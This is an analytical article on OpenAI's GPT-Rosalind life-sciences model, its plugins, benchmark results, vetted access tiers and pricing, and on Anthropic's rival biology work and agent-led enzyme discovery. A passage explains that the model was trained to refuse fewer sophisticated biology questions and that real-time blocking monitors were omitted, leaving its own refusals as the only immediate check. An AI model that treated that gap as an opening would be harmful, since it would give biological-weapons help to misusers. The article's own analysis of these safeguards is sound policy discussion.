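Better reasoning is of limited use if the model can't look up facts scattered over dozens of databases, so on launch day OpenAI also released a free plugin for Codex, its agent for writing and running computer programs. The plugin contains instructions for common research jobs and connects to more than 50 public databases and tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* names three of them. AlphaFold supplies predicted protein shapes, Bgee records where in the body genes are active, and BindingDB lists how strongly molecules bind to proteins. A chemist working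 on the bowel pill could ask which known molecules bind to the target protein and get measured values with their sources. Without the plugin, the model might answer from memory and get the numbers wrong.

In June OpenAI updated the model, basing it on GPT-5.5, then its flagship general model. It also added a second plugin, for next-generation sequencing (NGS), which reads millions of fragments of DNA or RNA at once. The resulting files are far too big for a language model to read directly. An experiment that measures 20,000 genes in each of 10,000 cells produces a table of 200 million numbers. OpenAI's help article *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* advises customers to leave such files in storage and tell the model where they are. The model then chooses an analysis, runs programs on the files and reads only the results.

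By mid-October OpenAI had also released a preview of Rosalind Workbench, a workspace inside ChatGPT and Codex that combines the scientific tools with viewers for sequences and protein structures. OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, describes a sequencing analysis in which the scientist supplies the files and sample details, checks the inputs, approves the analysis plan, follows the run, and inspects the quality measurements before deciding what to ask next. At launch the guided workflows covered only sequencing: quality checks on raw files and analysis of RNA from whole tissue samples or single cells.

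| Part | Use to a scientist | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | reasons about biological questions and carries out analyses over many steps | approved organizations |
| Research plugin | finds evidence in public databases and papers | any Codex user |
| NGS plugin | checks and processes sequencing data | any Codex user |
| Rosalind Workbench | guides sequencing analyses and displays the results | ChatGPT and Codex users, without GPT-Rosalind approval |

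People who could not use the specialized model could therefore still use most of the tools by running the plugins with OpenAI's general models.

### From a blood sample to a follow-up experiment

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the announcement of the June update, includes a demonstration of how the parts work together. In it, a scientist studies liquid biopsies, blood samples containing fragments of tumor DNA, to find mutations that could affect the choice of treatment.

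The NGS plugin first turns the records into an interactive notebook, a document that combines charts, text and the code behind them. It picks out recurring mutations, mutations that appear in only a small share of the DNA, and changes between samples over time. The scientist can then examine one mutation, KRAS G12C, more closely. KRAS is a gene for a protein that signals cells to grow, and in G12C the protein's twelfth amino acid has changed from glycine to cysteine.

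The rare mutations need care because sequencing machines make mistakes. Suppose three of 2,000 fragments show a certain mutation, and the machine makes that specific error once in 1,000 readings. It would produce two false readings on average, and three or more about a third of the time, so the three fragments would be poor evidence of a mutation. A good analysis has to report the number of fragments and the expected number of errors along with the mutation.

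Next, the research plugin looks up what scientists already know about KRAS G12C, including drugs that block the mutant protein and how tumors become resistant to them. The viewers show the altered building block, the same position in related proteins, and the pocket where a drug attaches. The altered building block is a cysteine, which the normal protein doesn't have at that position, and drugs against KRAS G12C attach to it. Finally, GPT-Rosalind uses the evidence to list possible follow-up steps, and an expert can go back and check each stage.

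A cancer specialist would learn little from the result, since KRAS G12C is among the best-known mutations in cancer and drugs against it are already on the market. The demonstration is better evidence that Rosalind is convenient, because the scientist would otherwise have to copy results between a sequencing program, several databases and a protein viewer. OpenAI doesn't report how long the whole task took with and without Rosalind.

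In another example from the June announcement, the NGS plugin was analyzing a single-cell experiment, in which two cells sometimes stick together and the machine measures them as one. The software that detects such pairs was missing, and the plugin reported this rather than silently skipping the check. The warning is useful because a scientist who receives a chart of cell types has no other easy way to know that some of the "cells" may be pairs.

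### The first benchmark results

In April OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with other models on two public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. One of them, BixBench, tests the analysis of real biological data. A typical task gives the model files from a study and a question to answer by writing and running an analysis. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind did best among models with published scores.

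LABBench2 covers a wider range of research work, including finding papers, querying databases, handling DNA sequences and designing laboratory procedures. GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model, on 6 of the 11 tasks. This is weak evidence that GPT-Rosalind is better overall, because if two models were equally good and there were no ties, each would have a 50% chance of winning at least six.

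The largest gain was on CloningQA. Cloning here means inserting one piece of DNA into another, usually so that bacteria will copy it. The model has to design the DNA pieces and choose the enzymes that cut and join them. All parts of the design have to work together, since an enzyme that also cuts in the middle of the wanted gene would ruin the experiment. A specialized model could well be worth having for a laboratory that does a lot of cloning, even if it were no better than GPT-5.4 at other tasks.

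### Ten attempts against human experts

OpenAI's third April test used unpublished data, which could not have been in GPT-Rosalind's training data. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, supplied RNA sequences and measurements of how well they worked. The model predicted how well given sequences would perform and, in a separate task, wrote new ones. OpenAI compared the results with 57 past scores by human experts in AI and biology.

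The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and around the 84th on writing sequences. So at most two of the 57 scores were higher on prediction, and about nine were higher on writing.

Taking the best of ten attempts raises such a figure a great deal. Imagine a model that is exactly as good as the experts, so that each of its submissions is like a random draw from their scores. A single submission would rank at the 50th percentile on average. The best of several would rank higher:

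average percentile of the best of n = 100 × n / (n + 1)

For ten submissions this is about the 91st percentile. The chance that at least one of the ten beats a given percentile is:

chance of beating percentile q = 1 − (q/100)¹⁰

A typical expert who could enter ten times and keep the best score would have a 40% chance of matching the prediction result, which was at the 95th percentile, and an 83% chance of beating the sequence-writing result, which was at the 84th.

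The true advantage from ten attempts was probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that the submissions are independent, and ten from one model may use much the same method and get similar scores. If they were almost identical, choosing the best would hardly raise the score, and the 95th percentile would be very impressive. The experts may also have had several attempts each, which would make the comparison fairer. OpenAI does not give the scores of the other nine submissions or the number of attempts behind each human score, so the result could be anything from ordinary to excellent.

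Whether ten attempts are a fair test also depends on the task. A laboratory that wants a better RNA sequence can make ten candidates, test them all and keep the best. But someone who needs a prediction usually has to choose one before the measurements exist, and can't tell which of the ten is most accurate. Allowing ten attempts is therefore reasonable for sequence design, where the model did less well, but hard to justify for prediction, where it achieved the more striking figure.

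### What the June update improved

OpenAI introduced four of its own benchmarks with the June update. MedChemBench covers medicinal chemistry, or turning a molecule into a useful drug. Its questions include how changing a molecule affects its strength and toxicity, and how to make the molecule from simpler chemicals. GeneBench requires complete analyses of genetic and other biological data, including the checks and corrections that make the answer reliable. LabWorkBench tests predictions of how changes to unpublished laboratory procedures would affect the outcome. LifeSciBench covers the widest range of tasks, from weighing evidence to communicating results, and outside experts judge the answers.

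OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, gives the scores as the percentage of tasks each model got right on a single attempt. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word.

| Benchmark | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 | 7% fewer |
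| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 | 31% fewer |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 | 3% more |
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 | 5% fewer |

The first two gains are small enough that luck could explain them. OpenAI's system card doesn't include the number of questions, but if there were 500 and each model tried each one once, two equally good models would often differ by two or three points. The larger gains, on LifeSciBench and LabWorkBench, are more convincing.

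On its product page OpenAI presents the same results as increases in "performance per token," and they look quite different. GeneBench comes first, with an increase of 53.7%. The figure is correct, but almost all of it comes from shorter answers:

(21.6 / 20.4) × (24,270 / 16,721) = 1.06 × 1.45 = 1.54

Accuracy rose by about 6% in relative terms, and the model used 31% fewer tokens. Shorter answers are cheaper and faster, which helps customers who run thousands of analyses. But a scientist who needs one correct analysis has almost the same chance of getting it as before, roughly one in five. If an expert needs an hour to check each answer, finding a correct one takes nearly five hours on average. Everyday work is probably easier than these tasks, because benchmark designers tend to choose hard questions so that models have room to improve.

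Several of the safety tests in the system card measure skills that drug researchers also need. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used and added realistic mistakes for the model to find. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 got 53% of these questions right and GPT-5.5 got 44%. This fits the gain on LabWorkBench and suggests that the extra training helped most with practical laboratory problems. On ProtocolQA, a similar test using widely published procedures, the two models scored about the same, at 36% and 37%.

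The new model did much worse at judging and designing molecules. In one test, it had to identify which of five similar proteins bind to a target. AlphaFold, the structure-prediction program, had confidently rated all five as likely to bind, but only one did in laboratory experiments. OpenAI gave the model the predicted 3D structures, a computer and a web browser, but did not tell it how many proteins to pick. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 found the right answer only 3% of the time, even with four attempts at each question. In another test, it designed DNA sequences to attract proteins that switch genes on and off, and beat a simple, freely available design program in only 14% of cases.

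The DNA result supports using the plugins. If a free program designs better DNA than the language model does, the model should run the program instead of writing the sequence itself, which is how OpenAI intends scientists to use Rosalind. But the protein result suggests that customers shouldn't expect the model to pick the one drug candidate out of five that will work, even when it can use a computer.

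All of these comparisons are with OpenAI's own models, so they show what the extra biology training added to GPT-5.5 but not how GPT-Rosalind compared with other companies' products. The gains were also small compared with how quickly general models were improving. By the fall OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, a newer general model, and the June scores can't show whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was still better at biology.

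### Who may use the model

Knowledge that helps people develop medicines can also help people do harm. A scientist developing a vaccine needs to know how a virus infects cells, and so might someone who wants to spread a disease. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, which covers vetted use of the company's general models, gives this risk as the reason for asking applicants about their organization and plans. The answers help OpenAI separate credible research groups from people with no scientific need for the information.

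The extra access matters because GPT-Rosalind answers questions that general models may refuse. According to the system card, OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, as GPT-5.5 might, and its main safeguard is choosing who can use the model. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI rated both models' biological and chemical capability as High, the second-highest level in its system for tracking severe risks. On a test of practical virology, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, at 51% against 54%. A company deciding whether to apply may therefore care more about the model's willingness to answer than about small differences in benchmark scores.

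To qualify, an organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have people and rules to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff on secure systems. OpenAI also checks that businesses are what they claim to be. After admitting an organization, OpenAI monitors its use with automated classifiers that flag suspicious activity and specialists who review some of the riskier cases. It can ask the organization for more information, and it can narrow or withdraw its access.

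In June, however, OpenAI chose not to have automated monitors block unsafe answers as the model produced them, although it does so for its more widely available flagship models. A vaccine company would probably set off such monitors often, and its scientists would lose time to false alarms. But if an approved employee turns malicious, or somebody steals the employee's password, only the model's own refusals can stop an unsafe answer in time, because the other checks happen afterward. The arrangement makes sense only if OpenAI chooses its customers well and they keep tight control of their accounts.

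OpenAI widened access in several steps:

- On April 16 it opened the preview to qualified business customers in the United States.
- On May 29 it launched a program for vetted developers and US government partners working on defenses against disease, as described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.
- In June it began admitting organizations worldwide, including some without an OpenAI enterprise account.
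- On September 11 it ended the preview and made the model generally available to eligible organizations.
- On October 15 it announced a plan for university laboratories.

OpenAI kept the vetting in place after general availability. Worldwide availability, which the September notice mentions, had begun in June. In practice, general availability meant that customers could treat GPT-Rosalind as a regular product and would soon have to pay for it.

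OpenAI also divided access into two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analyzing data and planning experiments, and comes with stricter monitoring. Research is for advanced biological work and requires a further review. A drug company with Discovery access for most of its chemists could still have to apply again for a team that works on viruses.

OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced the university plan, which gives eligible laboratories free access. Sina Finance's *OpenAI：Rosalind 学术计划提供最多 30 个* (2026) reports up to 30 seats (individual user accounts) for 12 months. This limit is presumably for each laboratory, since 30 seats would be very few for the whole plan. The plan is for laboratories at US universities, and the head of the laboratory or another designated leader has to apply. It excludes the API, so a biologist can analyze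 an experiment in Codex but can't build GPT-Rosalind into the laboratory's own software. The data protections for large business customers don't automatically apply, so a laboratory with patient data would have to check the terms first.

### Prices and a share of drug revenue

During the preview, using GPT-Rosalind did not count against customers' credits. From October 5, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for both tiers. That was half the standard price of GPT-6 Astra and two and a half times that of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper general model.

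Single tasks cost very little at these prices. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 produced about 27,000 tokens per question on MedChemBench, which cost 68 cents before input. It answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, so the output cost about $2.50 per correct answer. An hour of a chemist's time costs far more, so for most customers the main expense will be checking the answers.

In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had said that OpenAI could license its technology to a drug developer and take a share of the revenue if the drug succeeded. The published prices for GPT-Rosalind include no such share, though a private contract could.

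The appeal is the possible size of the payments. A 1% share of a drug with $1 billion in annual sales would be worth $10 million a year. About one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, so if every approved drug sold that well, OpenAI would receive an average of $1 million a year for each drug entering trials. To earn $1 million from output tokens, it would have to sell 40 billion of them, enough for about 1.5 million questions like those on MedChemBench. However, few drugs sell that well, and the payments from a drug would begin perhaps a decade later.

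A drug company has little reason to accept these terms while it can buy the same model for a few dollars per million tokens. It might agree if, for example, OpenAI trained a model on the company's own data or paid part of the development costs. The two sides would also have to agree on how much the model contributed to the drug. If the target came from GPT-Rosalind and human chemists spent four years finding the molecule, each side could reasonably claim most of the credit.

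OpenAI kept updating the model after it bought Orchestra. It published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on October 30 and later listed GPT-6 Rosalind at three times the earlier prices.

### No record of the drug program

In early October, Rosalind's tools were for research, mostly early in a drug program. OpenAI recommends GPT-Rosalind in its help article for early discovery biologists and people who analyze biological data by computer, and calls it most valuable for early discovery and forming hypotheses. The product page lists six uses: analyzing sequencing data, combining evidence, choosing targets, understanding proteins, comparing molecules and planning experiments. Each use ends with a finding or a suggestion for what to study next.

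For the bowel pill, GPT-Rosalind could help choose the protein to block, compare candidate molecules and look for mistakes in a failed experiment. It had no built-in record of when the animal studies would finish, which tablets the trial needed or who had promised to deliver them. If an experiment showed that patients would need twice the planned dose, the model could explain the biology and suggest a follow-up study. Somebody would have to give it the production plan and the trial schedule before it could work out that the CDMO would have to make twice as many tablets and that the trial might start late.

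A customer could have built some of this with OpenAI's existing products. Codex can edit a schedule, and approved organizations could use GPT-Rosalind in their internal software. But the customer would have had to design the plan, connect it to their records and decide which changes needed a person's approval. OpenAI warned in the help article that using a company's internal data was "not fully available out of the box" and might need custom work.

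OpenAI often described GPT-Rosalind as suited to "long-horizon" work, which on GeneBench means a long chain of steps in one analysis. A drug program also includes months when the agent has nothing to do until a supplier writes or a study ends. It then has to know what the company had planned, what has changed since, and whom to tell. Orchestra had already built software for maintaining such a plan, and OpenAI intends to add it to Rosalind.

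## Rival AI companies enter biology, January to September 2026

On January 12, OpenAI announced that it had bought Torch Health, its first health acquisition of 2026. Torch, a startup founded in 2024, makes a consumer app that gathers a person's medical records, such as hospital blood tests, pharmacy prescriptions and doctors' notes, in one place. The app has no direct use in developing drugs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys Torch to bring unified medical data into ChatGPT Health* (2026), it converts records to a standard form and can add recordings of visits to the doctor. The standard form helps because one laboratory may report a patient's hemoglobin as 13.5 grams per deciliter and another may report the same amount as 135 grams per liter.

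OpenAI bought Torch to improve ChatGPT Health, which it had previewed less than a week earlier. The service explains test results and helps people prepare for appointments. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but SiliconANGLE cites reports of about $100 million from The Information and roughly $60 million from CNBC. The outlets may have counted different things, such as retention bonuses, and there is no good reason to prefer either figure. AiSeek reports that in the same month OpenAI relaunched Crixet, a scientific writing program it had already bought, as Prism.

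### Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio

Anthropic, the maker of Claude and OpenAI's closest rival, made a much larger purchase in April when it bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup that had worked without publicity. The news came out on April 3, when the journalist Eric Newcomer published a letter from Dimension, a healthcare investor that owned half of Coefficient. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026) cites the letter for the price of more than $400 million in Anthropic stock. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase but would not comment on the price.

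Coefficient was about eight months old. AI Directory, citing TechCrunch, says it had fewer than ten employees and was building AI models for biological research, including planning drug research. Best AI Tools (2026) names Samuel Stanton and Nathan Frey as the founders, who had worked on computational drug discovery at Prescient Design, part of the drug company Genentech. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* adds a third co-founder, chief executive Aris Theologis, previously chief business officer at the biotech company Evozyne.

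The $400 million price works out to about $44 million for each of the company's nine employees. Revenue can't explain it, because a price of ten times annual revenue would require $40 million in yearly sales, which an eight-month-old company working in secret almost certainly did not have. Anthropic was mostly paying for the employees, and perhaps for models they had begun to build.

Even as a way of hiring, the deal looks expensive, because half the price went to Dimension, an investor, rather than to anyone who would work at Anthropic. The other half comes to at most $22 million per employee. Anthropic could have saved $200 million by offering each employee that much to leave Coefficient. But some might have refused or gone to a competitor, and those who accepted could not have brought Coefficient's models and code with them.

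Paying in stock also made the purchase easier to afford. By September Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a possible value of $2 trillion, of which $400 million is 0.02 percent. The company was probably worth less in April, but even at $400 billion the purchase would have diluted existing shareholders by 0.1 percent.

### Claude for Life Sciences and Claude Science

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, a product for biologists, in October 2025, six months before OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind. Sina's *拆解Anthropic的生命科学布局* (2026), a Chinese overview of Anthropic's biology work, says the product connected Claude to Benchling's laboratory records and 10x Genomics' sequencing tools. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* describes a built-in skill that checks the quality of single-cell RNA data, much like the later Rosalind plugin for sequencing. Anthropic later extended the product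 beyond laboratory scientists by adding connections for managing clinical trials and preparing applications to regulators.

Claude Science followed on June 30, 2026. It is a workspace that combines scientific databases, specialized biology models and computing power, and lets scientists trace a figure or result to its source. At the launch event, Alexander Tarashansky, who led its development, showed it searching for drug candidates for phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disease.

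Claude Science relies on other people's biology models for much of the specialized work. A protein designer, for example, might use one program to propose a shape, another to find a sequence of amino acids that folds into it, and a third to predict whether the result will bind to the target protein. Claude can run all three, adjust their settings and choose which designs to test. In August, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude did this. According to Sina, an outside laboratory tested 1,320 of the designs and found that 354, or 27%, bound to their targets. For 14 of the 15 targets, at least one design bound.

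The 27% is the more impressive figure. There were 88 designs per target on average, and with that many tries a method that succeeds only 3% of the time still has a 93% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.97⁸⁸ = 0.93

The average success rate also covers a wide range, from 0% to 90% depending on the target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that most of the targets were ones researchers often use to compare design methods. This let the results be compared with published ones, but drug companies are often interested in proteins that few people have studied. Binding is also an early step, well before the trials in which most drugs fail.

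In July Anthropic also made a deal close to Orchestra's line of work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*, reported that ICON, a large contract research organization, would give Claude to 40,200 staff who run clinical trials. Anthropic said that slow enrollment, rather than science, delays up to 80% of trials. "Up to" makes this a weak claim, and the figure doesn't measure how long the delays last. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was already selling AI for the operational side of drug development before OpenAI bought Orchestra.

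### A laboratory of its own

In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed this in the story, which Ya Libnan reproduced in *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). He said Anthropic could do some experiments much faster itself but would keep using outside laboratories. A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery.

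Fast results are especially useful when each experiment determines the next. An outside laboratory can work through a list of 1,320 proteins, but when a scientist is trying to find out what an unknown enzyme does, each result may change the plan, and waiting three weeks for a contractor after every step would be very slow. Anthropic was also trying to reduce the manual work. In August it released the Model Hardware Standard, which helps AI systems operate laboratory equipment. Kauderer-Abrams said such automation was at a very early stage.

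Anthropic formed the research group behind the lab in the spring of 2026 and introduced it on September 23 along with a first result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the project to earlier discoveries that began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature. CRISPR is the best-known example. Many bacteria carry a stretch of DNA in which a short sequence repeats, with fragments copied from viruses between the repeats. The bacteria make short RNA guides from these fragments, and a protein uses the guides to find and cut the DNA of the same viruses when they return. Scientists turned this system into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides.

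### What Claude found

The team asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how one agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could create new tasks during the search. In 21.5 hours, without human input, 949 agent sessions found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

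While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye." It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the systems array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. They occur mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, and each consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, but ARTs lack the genes for the cutting proteins that normally accompany CRISPR.

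Unlike the agent, ordinary search programs sort sequences by features that somebody has chosen in advance and miss anything else, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. A human expert can notice an unexpected feature but can't read 200,000 sequences. Yoon and colleagues also traced the model's recognition of the pattern to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA.

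Human scientists then did all the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In another group's published data from an infection, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA after 15 minutes. Each repeating unit is about 200 letters long, so even 21 of them total only 4,200 letters, or about 2% of the smallest genome a "jumbo phage" (the kind of virus in which ARTs occur) can have. The virus therefore seems to copy the array into RNA at least four times as heavily as its average DNA, which suggests that the array has a use.

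| Question | Answer in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Was the enzyme new? | no, earlier studies of a jumbo phage had identified it |
| Had anyone linked it to the repeats and the partner gene? | apparently not |
| Does the virus make RNA from the repeats? | yes |
| Is the enzyme active? | not shown |
| Does it act on that RNA? | not shown |
| What does the system do for the virus? | unknown |
| Can it edit genes? | unknown |

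### Why some scientists objected

Mills, citing Bloomberg, reports that some scientists called the findings overblown. Hunt (2026) also covered the dispute in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Several facts in the table may explain the criticism. The comparison with CRISPR makes people think of a gene-editing tool, but CRISPR is famous for what it does, and nobody knows what ARTs do. The enzyme was already known. Software for finding repeated DNA has existed for decades, so a biologist who had thought to run it on these viruses could have found the same pattern.

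Anthropic had acknowledged most of this in its announcement. It said that it did not know the system's function and that Claude had contributed only the computer analysis and hypotheses. It argued that the result is important because only a handful of known systems share these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) quotes Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, who read the paper and called the link between the enzymes and the repeats "genuinely intriguing."

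The two sides can agree on nearly all the facts and differ mainly over how much an unexplained pattern matters. ARTs are so far a modest discovery in biology. They would become much more interesting if experiments showed that the enzyme copies the array's RNA into DNA, or that the virus infects bacteria less well without the array.

The work is more impressive as a test of AI agents, because nobody had told them to look for repeats. But one good result doesn't show how often such a search succeeds. People also chose the enzyme family and picked ARTs from the 19 reports. If the other 18 contain nothing of value, a scientist has to read 19 reports to find one good lead, though that is far better than reading 200,000 sequences.

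The search was probably cheap. It used 215.6 million tokens, which would cost about $5,400 at $25 per million, the price OpenAI later set for GPT-Rosalind's output. Claude Mythos 5, the model Anthropic used, may cost several times more, but paying a scientist to do the same search would cost far more. Following up on the results is the expensive part. Sina says that one search can produce hundreds or thousands of candidate reports, many more than a laboratory can test, and that Anthropic has begun teaching Claude how experienced researchers choose which questions to pursue.

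### Building at Google and Amazon

Google's parent company, Alphabet, took the slower route of creating its own drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of AlphaFold. After years of work, Isomorphic had not tested a drug in people, and in January 2026 it postponed its first trial to the end of the year. Amazon also built its own product, Amazon Bio Discovery, rather than buying a startup.

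Companies that bought startups could face delays like Isomorphic's. An acquisition can save the year or two it takes to assemble a good team, but the team's drug candidates need the same animal studies and trials as anyone else's. Companies that build in-house can also lose their experts. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, has since joined Anthropic.

### Why AI companies are spending on biology

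The companies say they want to cure diseases, and some of their leaders are clearly sincere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a disease killed his father only a few years before a cure became available. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the life sciences offer by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world and are among Anthropic's largest areas of investment by staff and resources. Studying a virus enzyme with no known function is also an unlikely way to make a quick profit.

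This ambition is hard to separate from concern about reputation. One person familiar with Anthropic's plans told Reuters that the company wants results before staff and the public stop believing that AI's benefits justify its harms. Mills similarly says that the industry's leading companies want to be able to take credit for something like curing cancer.

Anthropic announced in June that it would do its own preclinical work in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive, and by late October this included rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, according to Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). A company trying to do the most good might well choose neglected diseases, but so might one that sells software to Novo Nordisk and Bristol Myers Squibb and doesn't want to compete with them. Anthropic has said it has no plans to run commercial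 trials. R&D World concluded that Anthropic was not really a drug developer and was "positioning itself to look like one" to the customers it wanted.

New revenue matters more as the AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Several investors told Axios that a key question is how far these companies can expand into new markets, and medicine is an obvious one after programming. But selling subscriptions to drug companies would have to go very well to make much difference to a company the size of Anthropic. Suppose ICON pays $100 a month for each of its 40,200 users:

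40,200 × $100 × 12 = $48 million a year

Anthropic would need about 20 contracts like this to earn $1 billion a year. If investors value the company at 20 times its revenue, that would add $20 billion, or 1% of a $2 trillion valuation. The market may be several times larger, because the real price could be higher and agents that work all day use far more tokens than people asking questions. Even then, this revenue would be a small part of the business for some years. When the companies go public, the hope of growth may be worth more to them than the revenue itself.

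The need for specialists and data explains some of the spending better. The price of Coefficient makes sense if Anthropic badly wanted a few people who understood both biology and AI. Anthropic also said it needed one team to do everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. If the lab runs an experiment that Claude suggested, Anthropic learns whether the suggestion was good and can use the result to improve the model. Published papers are a poor substitute because scientists seldom publish failed experiments.

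Drug companies have large collections of such results but are reluctant to share them. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from biotech and other industries to develop superhuman AI in those fields, and that many companies don't trust the two with their data. Anthropic can produce some laboratory data itself, but it can't produce a record of how a drug company decided to remake a failed batch or postpone a trial, because it doesn't run trials. To learn how people make such decisions, an AI company needs either customers who will share their records or staff who have built software for that work.

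## OpenAI announces the acquisition, October to December 2026

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose team had that experience. It gave the news to Axios as an exclusive and published its own announcement the same day. The purchase was already complete, but the web page's short description still describes OpenAI as "acquiring" the startup, probably because somebody wrote it before the deal closed.

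OpenAI said it wanted to help scientists make discoveries and manage the work of turning them into treatments, so that patients get those treatments sooner. It argued that AI had reached an "inflection point" and could now help with the specialized tasks of running a drug program. According to EconoTimes, scientists and program leaders remain responsible for the decisions. This division of responsibility describes Orchestra's existing software, and OpenAI could let agents do more in a later product.

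*OpenAI抢滩AI制药* (衡宇, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes the team's two leaders. Rajendra, the founder, had managed products for research and manufacturing at Benchling. Andy Xu, the chief technology officer, had studied at Peking University and Johns Hopkins, earned an MBA at Berkeley, and worked at Microsoft for almost 19 years. OpenAI already had plenty of people who could build language models, but Rajendra and Xu knew how drug companies organize their work and how to build software for large businesses.

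### From a finding to a new trial plan

The value of joining the two products is clearest when a scientific result changes a trial. The company developing the bowel pill has planned a phase II trial with 200 patients. The trial hospitals can find 25 suitable patients a month, so recruitment should take eight months. GPT-Rosalind then analyzes samples from an earlier study and finds that the pill probably works only in the roughly 40% of patients who have a certain gene variant.

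If the company still enrolls everyone, the average benefit will be only 40% as large as it expected. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the benefit:

patients needed = 200 / 0.4² = 1,250

Alternatively, the company can test patients for the variant and enroll only those who have it. It then needs 200 patients again, but has to test 500 to find them.

| Trial | Patients | Recruitment time |
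|---|---|---|
| Original plan, assuming the pill works for everyone | 200 enrolled | 8 months |
| Enroll everyone | 1,250 enrolled | 50 months |
| Enroll only patients with the variant | 500 tested, 200 enrolled | 20 months |

Testing for the variant is better than enrolling everyone, but it still adds a year. To get back to eight months, the company would need two and a half times as many hospitals. Each new hospital needs a contract, and somebody has to supply a genetic test before the first patient can join. An agent with access to the trial plan could add these tasks, recalculate the dates and draft a message to the people who negotiate the contracts. Without that access, the biologist who sees the result has to realize that it affects recruitment and tell the right person.

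The connection also means that a scientific mistake can affect the schedule. If GPT-Rosalind is wrong about the variant, the company will spend an extra year looking for a narrower group of patients and turn away the other 60%, who would also have benefited. On GeneBench, OpenAI's test of difficult genetic analyses, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was right only about a fifth of the time. The agent could reasonably prepare the new plan at once, but a scientist should check the finding before anyone changes the trial.

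### How OpenAI could combine the products

OpenAI could leave Orchestra's software as it is and connect Rosalind to it, much as the research plugin connects to public databases. A scientist using ChatGPT could then ask which studies a finding affects, and the answer would come from Orchestra's record of the program. This would be fairly quick to build, but people would have to keep using two products. Rebuilding the planning tools inside Rosalind Workbench would be more convenient but would take longer, since OpenAI would also have to move customers' plans and reconnect their accounting systems.

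OpenAI would also have to choose which model runs the agents. The company restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, which answers sensitive questions about viruses. A drug program's plan is also useful to lawyers, accountants and factory schedulers, who don't need a model with that ability. It would be sensible to use a general model for routine planning and GPT-Rosalind only for tasks that involve difficult biology.

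In September OpenAI promised that eligible organizations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models. The promise covers models, so a GPT-Rosalind customer can't assume that it includes Orchestra's planning tools, which OpenAI could sell separately.

Charging for tokens alone would bring in little. As a rough estimate, an agent might read 200 messages and documents a day for one drug program, using 22,000 tokens each time, including the relevant parts of the plan. At $15 per million input tokens, the price OpenAI later listed for GPT-6 Rosalind, this would cost:

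200 × 22,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $66 a day

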